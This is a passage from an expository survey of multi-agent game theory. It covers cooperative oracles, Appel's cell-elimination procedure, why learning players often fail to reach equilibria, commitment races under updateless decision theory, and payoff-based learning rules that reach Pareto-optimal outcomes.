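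The third post in *Cooperative Oracles* deals with this by asking who depends on whom. A player depends on another if the other's behaviour affects his payoff or what he considers fair, and dependence passes along chains. An alternative outcome is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player if

- he gains,
- nobody he depends on loses,
- and those who don't depend on him behave as before.

An outcome is stratified Pareto-optimal if no player has such an improvement. The prisoners depend on each other but not on the jailer, so his loss doesn't count when they move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The jailer can't undo the move, because any improvement for him must leave the behaviour of players who don't depend on him unchanged, and that includes the prisoners.

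With finitely many players, such an outcome always exists. To construct one, we start with a group whose members depend only on each other and choose a Pareto-optimal outcome for them among those they all consider fair. We then treat their behaviour as part of the rules of the game and repeat with the remaining players. In the example, the prisoners settle their game first, and the jailer has to accept the result.

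The construction can fail with infinitely many players, because there may be no group to start from. In one example, the players form an endless line with no first member. Each picks a number from 0 to 1 and receives that number as his payoff. If the player before him picked 0, he considers any number fair. Otherwise, he considers only half of that player's number fair. In every mutually fair outcome, some player has picked 0 and so has everyone before him. That player could gain by picking a positive number, so no outcome is optimal for everybody. The post therefore weakens the standard to include limits of stratified optima. The outcome in which everyone picks 0 meets this weaker standard, even though any one player could do better.

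A commenter on the post raises a more practical problem. Suppose the jailer must give a bonus of one ten-billionth of a unit to one prisoner or the other. The prisoners' payoffs now depend on him, so all three belong to the same group, and if their payoffs still sum to zero, every outcome is optimal again. Yet surely the prisoners should still ignore him. The reply accepts the objection and says that the group had not found a better notion of dependence. Another commenter suggests measuring how much one player's choice can change another's payoff, which would at least reflect how little the jailer matters.

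### Eliminating cells

A cooperative oracle is defined by its result, a Pareto-optimal fixed point, and the definition doesn't explain how players might reach one by themselves. Appel's forum post *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that lets them do so in any finite game. Appel credits the idea to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and extends it from two players with two actions each to any number of players and actions.

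The procedure divides each player's range of mixed strategies into small pieces. Choosing one piece for each player gives a cell, a small region of similar outcomes, and the payoffs at its centre are used for the whole cell. Each player has a response function that again satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. A player rules out a cell if, at every point in it, he would respond with a strategy other than the one he plays there. A fixed point leaves every player's strategy unchanged, so it can't lie in a cell that any player rules out.

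Each player ranks the cells by his own payoff. The ranking must also place any cell that is a Pareto improvement on another above it, which matters only when he himself is indifferent between the two. The players then go through rounds:

1. A random draw makes each player responsible for some of the cells that are already excluded.
2. Each player chooses a new response function, which must rule out all the cells he is responsible for.
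3. He may also rule out further cells, but only from the bottom of his ranking of the cells that remain.
4. If some player can't carry out his responsibilities, or nobody can exclude anything new, the players draw again.
5. The procedure ends when one cell is left.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that, for any given behaviour of the other player, a player cannot rule out all of his own choices.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the rounds work. Divide each player's cooperation rate at one half, so that he either mostly cooperates or mostly defects. The centres are then at rates of 3/4 and 1/4:

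| Player 1 / player 2 | Mostly cooperates | Mostly defects |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperates | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 3 |
| Mostly defects | 3, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

In the first round, neither player has any responsibilities. Player 1 rules out (1, 3), his worst cell, by mostly defecting whenever player 2 does. He would like to rule out (1.5, 1.5) next, but then he would have no response left to a player who mostly defects. Player 2 likewise rules out (3, 1). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

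The draw now assigns the two excluded cells, with four equally likely results. If each player gets the cell in which he would be exploited, nothing has changed and neither can rule out mutual defection. If one player gets both cells, he can't rule out both, because they touch at the point where both cooperation rates are exactly one half, and he would have no response left if the other player cooperated at that rate. In these three cases the players draw again.

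In the fourth case, each player must rule out the cell in which he would exploit the other. For player 1 this is (3, 1), so he mostly cooperates whenever player 2 does. Player 2 now rules out (1, 3), so player 1 no longer has to protect himself against it. He can therefore rule out (1.5, 1.5) as well, by mostly cooperating even when player 2 mostly defects. Player 2 does the same, and the procedure ends at (2.5, 2.5). Reaching this outcome takes four draws on average.

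The procedure thus excludes the lopsided outcomes first and mutual defection second, in the same order as Fourny's elimination of outcomes under perfect prediction. It works the same way in the Stag Hunt, ending in the cell where both players mostly hunt stag.

### Why it ends on the Pareto frontier

The final cell is on the Pareto frontier of the cells, meaning that no other cell is better for some player and worse for none. Every player would rank such a cell above the final one. Since players exclude cells only from the bottom of their rankings, whoever excluded the better cell would have had to exclude the final one as well.

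The harder part is to show that the players never get stuck with two or more cells. Appel's proof finds an assignment that always lets them make progress:

1. Take the last player's worst remaining cell. Look for another remaining cell in which the last player behaves differently, and call it the backup.
2. Make the last player responsible for every excluded cell in which his behaviour differs from the backup. He can rule all of these out by moving towards his part of the backup whenever he is in or near one of them.
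3. From the excluded cells that are left, give the next-to-last player those in which his behaviour differs from the backup, and so on. Every excluded cell differs from the backup in somebody's behaviour, so every one finds an owner.
4. The last player's worst remaining cell also differs from the backup in his own behaviour. He can therefore rule it out in the same way.

If the last player behaves the same way in all the remaining cells, the argument starts with the next-to-last player instead. Two different cells must differ in at least one player's behaviour, so some player can always exclude one. There are finitely many assignments, so random draws will eventually produce a useful one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the backup is mutual cooperation, and in the useful assignment each player gives up exploiting the other.

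The result is a fixed point of the players' final response functions but not a Nash equilibrium of the base game. At the centre of the final cell, each player cooperates with probability 3/4 and gets 2.5, but either could get 3.25 by defecting.

The final response functions are also not in equilibrium in the response game. Player 1 has ruled out both cells in which he mostly defects, so he now mostly cooperates whatever player 2 does. If player 2 could replace his response function with permanent defection after the last round, he too would get 3.25. Matching players and CliqueBot punish such a switch, but these players can no longer do so.

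Appel argues that responsibility for another player's excluded cells is little burden, since nobody could have played those cells. This holds only if some player is responsible for each excluded cell and fulfils that responsibility. When player 1 stops guarding against exploitation, he relies on player 2 not to exploit him. The procedure therefore assumes that its rules bind the players to the end. Taylor said that this kind of agreement would remove the dilemma without any metagame.

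### Chicken and the luck of the draw

With the swerving rates divided at one half, Chicken has these cells:

| Player 1 / player 2 | Mostly swerves | Mostly goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly swerves | 2.625, 2.625 | 1.375, 2.875 |
| Mostly goes straight | 2.875, 1.375 | 1.125, 1.125 |

Both drivers rank the bottom right cell last, and both rule it out in the first round by mostly swerving when the other mostly goes straight. Neither can rule out anything else yet. The next draw decides the game by making one of them responsible for the bottom right cell.

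Suppose it is player 1. He has to keep swerving when player 2 goes straight, so he can't rule out (1.375, 2.875), his worst remaining cell. Player 2 can mostly go straight whatever happens, which rules out his two lowest-ranked cells, (2.875, 1.375) and (2.625, 2.625), and leaves only his favourite. The result is the same if player 2 excludes just one cell per round. Once (2.875, 1.375) is gone, the two remaining cells differ only in player 2's behaviour, so only player 2 can exclude either of them.

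In Chicken, the random assignment therefore decides who gains. The driver who isn't made responsible for preventing the crash acts like the driver without a steering wheel, and the other has to give way. Each outcome of the draw is on the Pareto frontier, but before the draw each driver expects only 2.125, the average of 2.875 and 1.375. Both would be better off if they agreed to end in the cell where both mostly swerve. Unlike Fourny's procedure, however, Appel's always produces an answer.

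Dividing the strategies more finely makes the cells approximate the real game more closely. If each player's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma has ten intervals instead of two, the best symmetric cell gives each player a payoff of 2.9. But the frontier then also contains asymmetric cells, such as one that gives one player 2.6 and the other 3, and the proof doesn't determine which frontier cell the players will reach.

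### Objections to the procedure

In comments on the post, Demski raises two objections, one of which is to the rule that players must rank Pareto improvements higher. A selfish player who gets 4 in two different cells has no reason to care whether the other player gets 4 or 0, but the rule makes him care. Demski thinks it especially unlikely that a more general theory of decisions would lead to such a rule. Appel concedes in the post that purely selfish interest doesn't motivate the rule, although the rule is compatible with selfishness.

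Demski's other objection is more damaging. Payoffs at the centre of a cell are only approximately right for the rest of the cell, and a tiny error can make the procedure miss an enormous improvement. Suppose the procedure ends in a cell whose centre pays three players 2, 2 and 3. Another centre pays 100, 100 and 2.9999999, which is not a Pareto improvement because the third player loses a ten-millionth of a unit. But a point very near that centre pays 100, 100 and 3, which is a Pareto improvement. Smaller cells reduce the error, but any error above zero can have this effect, so the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for all but one player however small the cells are.

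Appel accepts this and proposes a weaker goal, which also makes the awkward ranking rule unnecessary. If players rank cells only by their own payoffs, the procedure still avoids any cell when another is better for every player. With small cells, the goal would be an outcome where no alternative gives every player a gain of more than a small amount δ. This standard is robust to small errors in the payoffs, and Appel planned to prove that sufficiently small cells meet it.

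The reply makes the claim defensible by weakening it to a standard that (2, 2, 3) still meets, since moving to (100, 100, 3) doesn't help the third player. Appel notes that the two standards differ only when some player's payoffs are exactly equal, a coincidence that a little noise would remove. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they agree, because if neither player fully cooperates, both gain when both cooperate slightly more. But Demski's example shows that near-ties cause trouble too. With noise, the third player might lose a ten-millionth of a unit by the move, and (2, 2, 3) would then be Pareto-optimal in the strict sense as well. The objection would then apply to Pareto optimality itself, which doesn't count a move as an improvement if one player loses even trivially, however much the others gain.

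### Appel's case against cooperative oracles

Appel later became pessimistic about the whole approach. *Confusions re* objects that cooperative oracles treat a player as a strategy paired with a payoff function, without requiring any relation between the two. The oracle takes a player's preferences from his payoff function, but his behaviour comes entirely from his strategy.

A player who maximises his payoff has a strategy that fits his payoff function, but players who match each other's cooperation rate may not. Giving one of two such matching players a payoff function that rewards mutual defection changes neither his strategy nor the fixed points. It does make every shared cooperation rate Pareto-optimal, because a higher rate raises one player's payoff and lowers the other's. The oracle may then choose mutual defection because of a payoff function that has no effect on what either player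 does.

Appel adds that many situations are games against something that follows a very simple strategy. For example, the sun rises whatever anyone does, and a virus responds to the choice of medicine. One could attach a payoff function to either, but it would not explain its behavior. Appel concludes that a player is just a strategy, and that building in payoff functions at the lowest level was a mistake.

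If that is right, a cooperative oracle lacks the information it needs, because Pareto optimality compares outcomes by what the players want, and a strategy alone may not reveal this. One commenter on *Confusions re* agrees about the payoff functions but still thinks reflective oracles are a good idea. The two positions are compatible because a reflective oracle only has to report truthfully what programs do. A cooperative oracle also has to decide which of several true reports would be best for the players, and it needs their payoff functions to do that.

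## Why convergence is hard when both players adapt

Players with no oracle and no binding, agreed procedure can reach a fixed point only by adjusting to each other, and they may never reach one.

A stag hunter and a hare hunter who always revise their choices at the same time can keep swapping actions forever. Each alternates between payoffs of 0 and 3, for an average of 1.5, which is less than they would get in any equilibrium of the game, even the one where both hunt hare and get 2.

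This cycle ends if the hunters have some inertia, meaning that each sometimes repeats his last action instead of revising it. If each revises with probability 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance each round that exactly one of them does, after which both hunt the same animal and stick with it. They settle after two rounds on average, but they are as likely to settle on hare as on stag.

Inertia does not help in Matching Pennies, where one player always wants to switch. The players can instead use fictitious play, which means responding to the whole record of each other's actions, as the hunters did when they counted ten past hunts. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews work from the 1950s that established that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

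In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which fictitious play never converges. In one version, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 gets 1 if the numbers match, and player 2 gets 1 if his number is the next one up, with 1 following 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses the three numbers with equal probability and has an expected payoff of 1/3. Under fictitious play, they can cycle through the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1). A player changes his number only when a different number becomes the most common among the other player's past choices, which takes longer as the game goes on. In the long run each pair lasts about 47 per cent longer than the one before, so the frequencies of the three numbers keep fluctuating.

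Both players in Shapley's game do better than they would at the equilibrium. In each round of the cycle, one of them gets a payoff of 1, and each player's average payoff eventually varies between about 0.41 and 0.59. The hunters, by contrast, do worse when they fail to converge.

### Learning a response that keeps changing

A player who chooses between response functions has to predict how the other player will react, which is harder than predicting an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is the better choice if the other player's responsiveness is above 1/3. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability 0.75 after cooperation and 0.25 after defection, a responsiveness of 0.5. A player who doesn't know this must try both actions and compare the reactions. Even if he tries each equally often, he needs about a hundred rounds to be reasonably sure that the responsiveness is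 above 1/3.

The other player is also learning. If his responsiveness falls by 0.002 per round, it drops from 0.5 to 0.3 over those hundred rounds. The average is still 0.4, so a player who uses it would cooperate even though defection has already become the better choice. Using only the latest rounds would make the estimate more current but too noisy to rely on. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as learning with a moving target, because each player's revision prompts the others to revise.

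When one player tests the other, the test also changes what the other player sees. Suppose both players want a clean comparison, so each tosses a coin to choose every action. Each then correctly finds that the other doesn't respond to his actions, so his best response is to always defect. But neither has learned how the other behaves when he isn't running a test.

When both players defect, neither player sees how the other would react to cooperation. A player can find out by cooperating once, defecting again while he waits for the reaction, and cooperating from then on if the other reciprocates. Suppose he values each round 90 per cent as much as the one before and thinks the other either copies his previous move or always defects. The test is then worthwhile only if he thinks copying is more than about 6 per cent likely. Testing defection when both players cooperate can do him even more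 harm, because an opponent who never forgives will never cooperate again.

One remedy is to keep one player's rule nearly fixed while the other learns. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that combinations of fast and slow learners have proven guarantees only in special classes of games. The arrangement can also favour the slow learner. In Chicken, for example, if the slow learner starts by driving straight, the other driver learns to swerve.

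### Beliefs with a grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat the same game forever can learn to predict each other under certain conditions. The players see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. Each has beliefs about the other's strategy for the whole repeated game, updates them by Bayes' rule, and maximises his expected payoff, giving less weight to later rounds. Crucially, each player's beliefs must give positive probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition known as a grain of truth. Play then comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

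The proof relies on the fact that such a player can be surprised only so often. Suppose he initially gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the other player's true strategy, which never randomises. Each time he sees an action he thought was only 50 per cent likely, the probability he gives to the true strategy doubles. That probability can't exceed 1, so he can be this uncertain at most nine times in an infinite game. Smaller errors can happen more often, but they must die out too. Once both players predict each other well and choose best responses to their predictions, their play is close to equilibrium.

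The equilibrium they approach need not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose each player thinks the other will either always defect or cooperate until he sees a defection and then defect forever. Each values the next round half as much as the current one. If he gives the cooperative strategy a probability of 60 per cent, he expects 4 from cooperating at first and 3.8 from defecting. At 40 per cent, he expects 3 from cooperating and 3.2 from defecting. Two players who start at 60 per cent cooperate forever, while two who start at 40 per cent defect forever. In both cases, each player gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses, and play confirms the one he thought more likely.

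Kalai and Lehrer used a similar example, with strategies that cooperate until some set time or until the other defects. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat to this set breaks the condition, because the best response to such beliefs may no longer be in the set. Suppose a player with the same preferences thinks the other is equally likely to be a permanent defector or to play tit-for-tat. His best plan is to defect in the first round, when the other's action reveals which he is, and to cooperate from then on if the other cooperated. Neither player considered that the other might use this plan. If both use it, each sees the other defect, takes him for a permanent defector and never cooperates.

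### Why the condition is hard to meet

Having players consider more strategies does not always solve this problem. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many repeated games, players who consider a rich enough set of strategies cannot both learn to predict those strategies and respond optimally.

Matching Pennies shows why convergence is hard when both players adapt. Suppose player 1, who wins if the pennies match, follows a definite rule that is optimal given his beliefs. If he considers every strategy about as complicated as his own, he must consider the strategy "work out what player 1 will show, and show the other side". He loses every round against this strategy, though he would win every round if he had learned to predict it. So either he can't learn some of the strategies he considers, or he leaves out strategies that are hardly more complicated than his own.

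In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related conflict in games where players don't know each other's payoffs. They shifted the payoffs of a game like Matching Pennies by small random amounts and told each player only his own. In equilibrium, each player mixes in exactly the proportions that make the other indifferent. But a player who maximises his expected payoff against a forecast of the other's play will almost always find one side strictly better and play it with certainty. If both do this and both forecasts are accurate, one of them is knowingly choosing the losing side. Foster and Young proved that in some games like this, rational players can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a forecast, the other sees what he does and may react in a way that makes the forecast wrong.

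### What a shared oracle repairs

Leike and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem by giving all players access to the same reflective oracle. Without the oracle, a forecast that combines every computable strategy is not itself computable, so a player who uses that forecast is computationally more powerful than any opponent he considers. The oracle lets players compute both the forecast and a best response to it, so the strategies they consider can include their own as well as all computable ones.

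The set still includes the strategy of doing the opposite of what player 1 will do, but this strategy no longer causes a contradiction, because the oracle can randomise player 1's action when player 1 is indifferent.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in every computable repeated game. They add that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian, and that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove this case correctly.

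Players face a further problem if they must also learn the rules of the game. A Bayesian who believes that an action might do permanent harm may never try it, and so never find out that it is safe. Leike and colleagues show that players explore enough to converge to approximate equilibria if they act for a while on a hypothesis drawn at random from their beliefs.

These results still require all players to consult the same oracle, and no program can compute such an oracle exactly. A program can produce estimates that eventually approach the right answers, but it can't determine when they are close enough. The game must also be computable, which excludes Foster and Young's example because a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certainly uncomputable.

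Even if the players converge to an equilibrium, it may be a bad one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), says that its convergence theorem doesn't imply cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

### Rules for adjusting without beliefs

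Players may fail to reach an equilibrium even if they don't need to form beliefs about whole strategies. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied players who adjust their mixed strategies smoothly over time. Each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and his own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell call such rules uncoupled and prove that none of them converges to equilibrium in every game.

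The crucial step is that a player who is already choosing a best response must not move. Since he doesn't know the others' payoffs, the current profile might be an equilibrium, and a rule that moved him away from it would fail in that game. Now suppose three players stand in a ring, each of whose payoffs depend only on his own strategy and the next player's. At the equilibrium, each is indifferent between two actions. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be small deviations from it. If only player 1 deviates, he is still choosing a best response, so he doesn't correct himself. The rates of change are therefore approximately

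z₁′ = az₂, z₂′ = bz₃ and z₃′ = cz₁,

where a, b and c describe how strongly each player reacts to the next. A deviation that grows at rate λ must satisfy λ³ = abc. If abc isn't zero, one of the three solutions has a positive real part, so some small deviations grow and carry the players away from equilibrium.

Milionis and colleagues ask whether players could succeed if their adjustments could also depend on each other's payoffs. They prove that in some games no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. Their example has these payoffs:

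| Player 1 / player 2 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Second | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Third | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine pure profiles are equilibria. Together with certain mixtures of neighbouring ones, they form a closed loop, while the set of all mixed profiles is a solid region without holes. A continuous rule that carried every profile to the loop and left the equilibria in place would be like shrinking a disc onto its rim without tearing it, which is impossible. Under any continuous rule, then, some players must cycle, settle somewhere that isn't an equilibrium or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

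The theorem has little bearing on whether players can reach a good outcome. In this game, both players get the highest possible payoff, 1, if both choose their first action. This is an equilibrium, and players could head straight for it from any starting point. That wouldn't count as convergence under the theorem's definition, which requires a rule to treat all the equilibria on the loop alike, including those where a player gets −1.

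*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) makes a similar point about moving straight towards one chosen equilibrium. This gets players there in every game, but they must first find the equilibrium. The direction of a single step defines a line through that equilibrium, and the paper shows how to find any equilibrium on a given line quickly. If players could always compute a step quickly, they could therefore always find an equilibrium quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible even with two players.

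Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle applies to every rule that converges to equilibrium in all games. This is hard to prove because a rule whose individual steps are easy to compute might still need an enormous number of them. They also show that a common style of proof is unlikely to work, because someone who checks a rule at a limited number of points may learn nothing about where the equilibria are, even if following the rule would eventually lead there.

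Aiming for an approximate equilibrium doesn't remove the problem. Milionis and colleagues extend their theorem to profiles in which nobody can gain more than a fixed amount by switching strategy alone, up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This version also holds for a range of games with similar payoffs. But their results don't cover rules that use chance or memory. They note that Hart and Mas-Colell found a random uncoupled rule that does converge to approximate equilibria.

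### The cost of finding a good equilibrium

Players seeking a Pareto-optimal equilibrium may be unable to tell whether one exists. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm prove in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that this question is NP-hard, even in symmetric two-player games, so a method that always answered it quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. In the games they construct, a good equilibrium would be optimal even if the players could cooperate, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unusual definition of "good".

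*On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) shows that deciding whether a three-player game has a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Every game in the proof has an equilibrium that gives each player −1. Any other equilibrium gives each player 0 and is Pareto-optimal. Players at the −1 equilibrium therefore can't easily tell whether a better one exists.

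These results concern the hardest cases as games grow. They are evidence against any claim that a general learning rule quickly reaches a Pareto-optimal equilibrium whenever a game has one. They don't explain why two hunters fail to agree on hunting stag, since both can see from a table of four outcomes that it is the better equilibrium.

### Paths that do reach equilibrium

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove a more encouraging result about satisficing paths. These are sequences of strategy profiles in which a player who is already best responding must keep his strategy, while anyone else may switch to any strategy. In any finite game, every starting profile has a satisficing path to a Nash equilibrium that takes at most as many steps as there are players.

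In Matching Pennies, suppose both players show heads, so player 1 wins and player 2 is dissatisfied. If player 2 switched to tails, player 1 would become dissatisfied and the usual cycle would continue. Suppose player 2 instead shows tails three quarters of the time. Player 1 would now do better by switching to tails, and player 2 would do better by always showing tails. Since both are free to change, they can both switch to tossing a fair coin, which is the equilibrium.

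The proof uses the same idea with any number of players. At each step, dissatisfied players choose strategies that leave them dissatisfied and make someone else dissatisfied. If everyone becomes dissatisfied, they can all move to an equilibrium together. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that if the dissatisfied players cannot make anyone else dissatisfied, they can move to an equilibrium while the others keep their strategies. Players may have to accept lower payoffs along the way, whereas most learning algorithms try to improve a player's payoff at every step.

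This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the jumps aren't continuous and the right jumps depend on everyone's payoffs. It also doesn't give players a way to find the path. In the proof, someone who knows the whole game chooses each step, and finding the final equilibrium may be very hard. Dissatisfied players could search at random, but real learners can only estimate whether they are choosing a best response. Yongacoglu and colleagues don't know whether their theorem still holds if players must also stay put when they are only close to a best response.

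A satisficing path also ends at the first equilibrium it reaches, whether good or bad. Two players who both hunt hare in the Stag Hunt are satisfied, as are two who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither pair changes strategy.

### Commitment races

Players can also change the level at which they respond, and each has a reason to respond one level above the other. In Chicken, this means committing to go straight before the other driver does.

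Suppose that before they play, both drivers can throw their steering wheels out of the window, and they choose simultaneously whether to do so. This choice is itself a game of Chicken, except that if neither driver commits, each gets 2 instead of 3, where 2 is the expected payoff of ordinary Chicken's mixed equilibrium.

More generally, let W be what each driver expects if neither commits. If the other commits with probability c, committing pays 4(1 − c) and waiting pays c + (1 − c)W. In the symmetric equilibrium these are equal, so

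c = (4 − W)/(5 − W),

and each driver expects 4/(5 − W). Adding earlier and earlier chances to commit gives:

| Chances to commit before the game | Probability that a driver commits at the first chance | Overall probability of a crash | Each driver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | 67% | 47% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 73% | 56% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 74% | 59% | 1.02 |
| very many | 75% | 60% | 1 |

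In a game of chicken, a driver benefits from being the only one who can commit to going straight. When both drivers can commit, each additional chance to do so lowers both drivers' expected payoffs, until they are no better than the payoff from always giving way to someone going straight. This race to commit also has Pareto-optimal equilibria, in which one particular driver commits at once and the other waits. But if the drivers are in identical positions, they have no basis for deciding who should go first.

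In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that this is a serious problem for updateless decision theory (UDT). According to UDT, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. This lets it bully opponents who respond to what they learn about it, or refuse to be bullied itself. But when two such agents meet, each wants to commit first and also to know how the other will respond. Choosing a whole policy takes more thought than choosing an action, and committing early leaves less time for it. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

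Being able to predict the other player can even be a disadvantage. In the comments on Demski's post, one participant proposes a program that plays Chicken by choosing the action with the best payoff it can prove it will get. Another says that if such a program had enough computing power to simulate him, he would go straight, because the program would foresee this and swerve. The program would then get a payoff of 1, while he would get 4 despite being the worse predictor.

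The program's defender suggested deliberately crashing into opponents who become stubborn in order to exploit it. If such opponents expect a crash more than a quarter of the time, stubbornness brings them less than the 3 they would get if both swerved. But the threat deters only people who choose to be stubborn because they expect it to work. Crashing into someone who would have gone straight anyway lowers the program's payoff by 1 without deterring anyone. An opponent may also commit to ignoring the threat, which restarts the race to commit one level higher.

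Demski thinks players need to learn which equilibrium they are in, and they can't do that if they commit before seeing any evidence. But learning from repeated play, real or imagined, turns a single game into a repeated one. The players can then reward and punish each other, so by the folk theorem the game can have bad equilibria as well as good ones.

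## Learning rules that reach Pareto-optimal outcomes

Players who reach an equilibrium by learning may end up at a bad one. Some learning rules are therefore designed to reach good outcomes directly, and the simplest of them doesn't use best responses.

### Content and discontent players

In 2014 Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao published a rule for repeated games in which each player sees only his own actions and payoffs. He doesn't need to know the rules of the game, or even that there are other players. He is always either content or discontent, and he remembers a baseline action and the payoff it brought. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, ε is a small number, and c is at least the number of players.

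1. A content player repeats his baseline action, except that with probability ε^c he tries a different one.
2. If his action and payoff both match the baseline, he stays content.
3. A discontent player picks an action at random.
4. If he was discontent, or if his action or payoff has changed, the latest action and its payoff u become his baseline. He is then content with probability ε^(1−u), and otherwise discontent.

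*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) restates the 2014 paper's theorem that, as ε shrinks to zero, the players spend almost all their time at outcomes with the highest possible sum of payoffs. Such outcomes are always Pareto-optimal, because a Pareto improvement would raise the sum.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the rule works. Dividing the payoffs by 5 puts them on the right scale. While both players are discontent, they reach each of the four outcomes equally often, but some outcomes are more likely than others to make both players content:

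| Outcome | Scaled payoffs | Chance that both become content | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | ε^0.8 | 2.5% |
| one cooperates, the other defects | 0, 0.8 | ε^1.2 | 0.4% |
| both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | ε^1.6 | 0.06% |

Multiplying the two players' probabilities adds their exponents, so the total exponent is 2 minus the sum of the payoffs. Once both players are content, they stay at any of these outcomes until one of them experiments, which happens at the same rate in all of them. The players therefore spend the most time at the outcome they are most likely to enter, which is mutual cooperation. With ε at 0.01, they are 6 times as likely to enter it as each lopsided outcome and 40 times as likely to enter it as mutual defection. With ε at one in a million, the factors are about 250 and 63,000.

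Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, but the players settle there. Occasionally one tries defecting and gets 4 instead of 3. This drops the other player's payoff to 0, which almost certainly makes that player discontent. The discontent player starts acting at random, so the defector's payoff soon changes too. The defector can keep getting 4 only if the other player becomes content with 0, which has probability only ε each time.

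The same rule leads to mutual stag hunting in the Stag Hunt and mutual swerving in Chicken. A variant that Bary Pradelski and Young published in 2012 instead selects the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest sum of payoffs, so it leads to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The theorem requires the game to be interdependent. This means that for any division of the players into two groups, and whatever actions they are playing, each group can change the payoff of someone in the other by changing its own actions. Otherwise some players may not notice that others are still discontent. For example, a player whose payoff depends only on his own action will settle on whatever is best for him, even if it is terrible for everyone else. According to *Pareto Optimality Without Communication* (2026), a blog post about the rule, the original paper also contains a proof that no uncoupled rule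 reaches the highest sum of payoffs in every finite game.

### What the rule costs

The rule is slow because all players must become content at almost the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with ε at 0.01, two discontent players both cooperate and become content about once in 160 rounds. For ten discontent players who each get 0.6 if all cooperate, the chance that they all cooperate and become content in a given round is about one in 100 billion.

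Two players can often reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. *Pareto Optimality Without Communication* simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 0.75 and a lone defector gets 0.8. After 100 rounds, about 85 per cent of 100 runs were at mutual cooperation with ε at 0.05, and about 60 per cent with ε at 0.01. These payoffs make cooperation unusually easy to accept, and the code in the post also favours it by making cooperation both players' default baseline.

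Raising ε makes players settle faster but also makes them easier to exploit. *Pavlov Generalizes* points out that players who settle easily will accept a bad offer from a bully who never makes a better one. With ε at 0.3, a discontent player facing a permanent defector becomes content with 0 in 30 per cent of cases and with mutual defection in 38 per cent, so he hardly distinguishes between them. With ε at 0.01, he is two and a half times as likely to accept mutual defection as 0, but he settles so rarely that other players have little reason to offer him anything. The post recommends a moderate ε and accepts that players will sometimes settle on the wrong outcome.

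Maximising the sum of payoffs can also leave one player with less than he could guarantee himself. If a lone defector gets 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the outcomes where only one player defects have a sum of 10, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. The players then spend long periods in one of these outcomes, where the cooperator gets 0 although he could guarantee himself 1 by defecting. The sum also depends on how each player's payoffs are scaled, which is arbitrary.

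Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the theorem to games with random disturbances. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes a version by Menon and Baras in which players tell their neighbours whether they are content. This version does not require interdependence, as long as the network of payoffs and messages connects all players. Later versions with messages also guarantee good performance within a limited time, but they assume that every player can always reach every other. The 2026 paper allows the links to change over time and bounds the expected payoff that players lose while learning.

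### Haggling

Kosoy has proposed a different rule, infra-Bayesian haggling, in which players see each other's actions and form hypotheses about them. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning from hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, I might hypothesize that the other player will cooperate after I cooperate, but make no prediction about what he does after I defect. Each hypothesis implies a payoff, the most a player can guarantee himself if the hypothesis is true.

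Each player starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. He then proceeds as follows:

1. He discards every hypothesis that contradicts what he has seen.
2. Among the rest, he finds those that promise the most and picks one at random, weighted by his prior.
3. He plays the best strategy against it until something contradicts it, then returns to step 1.

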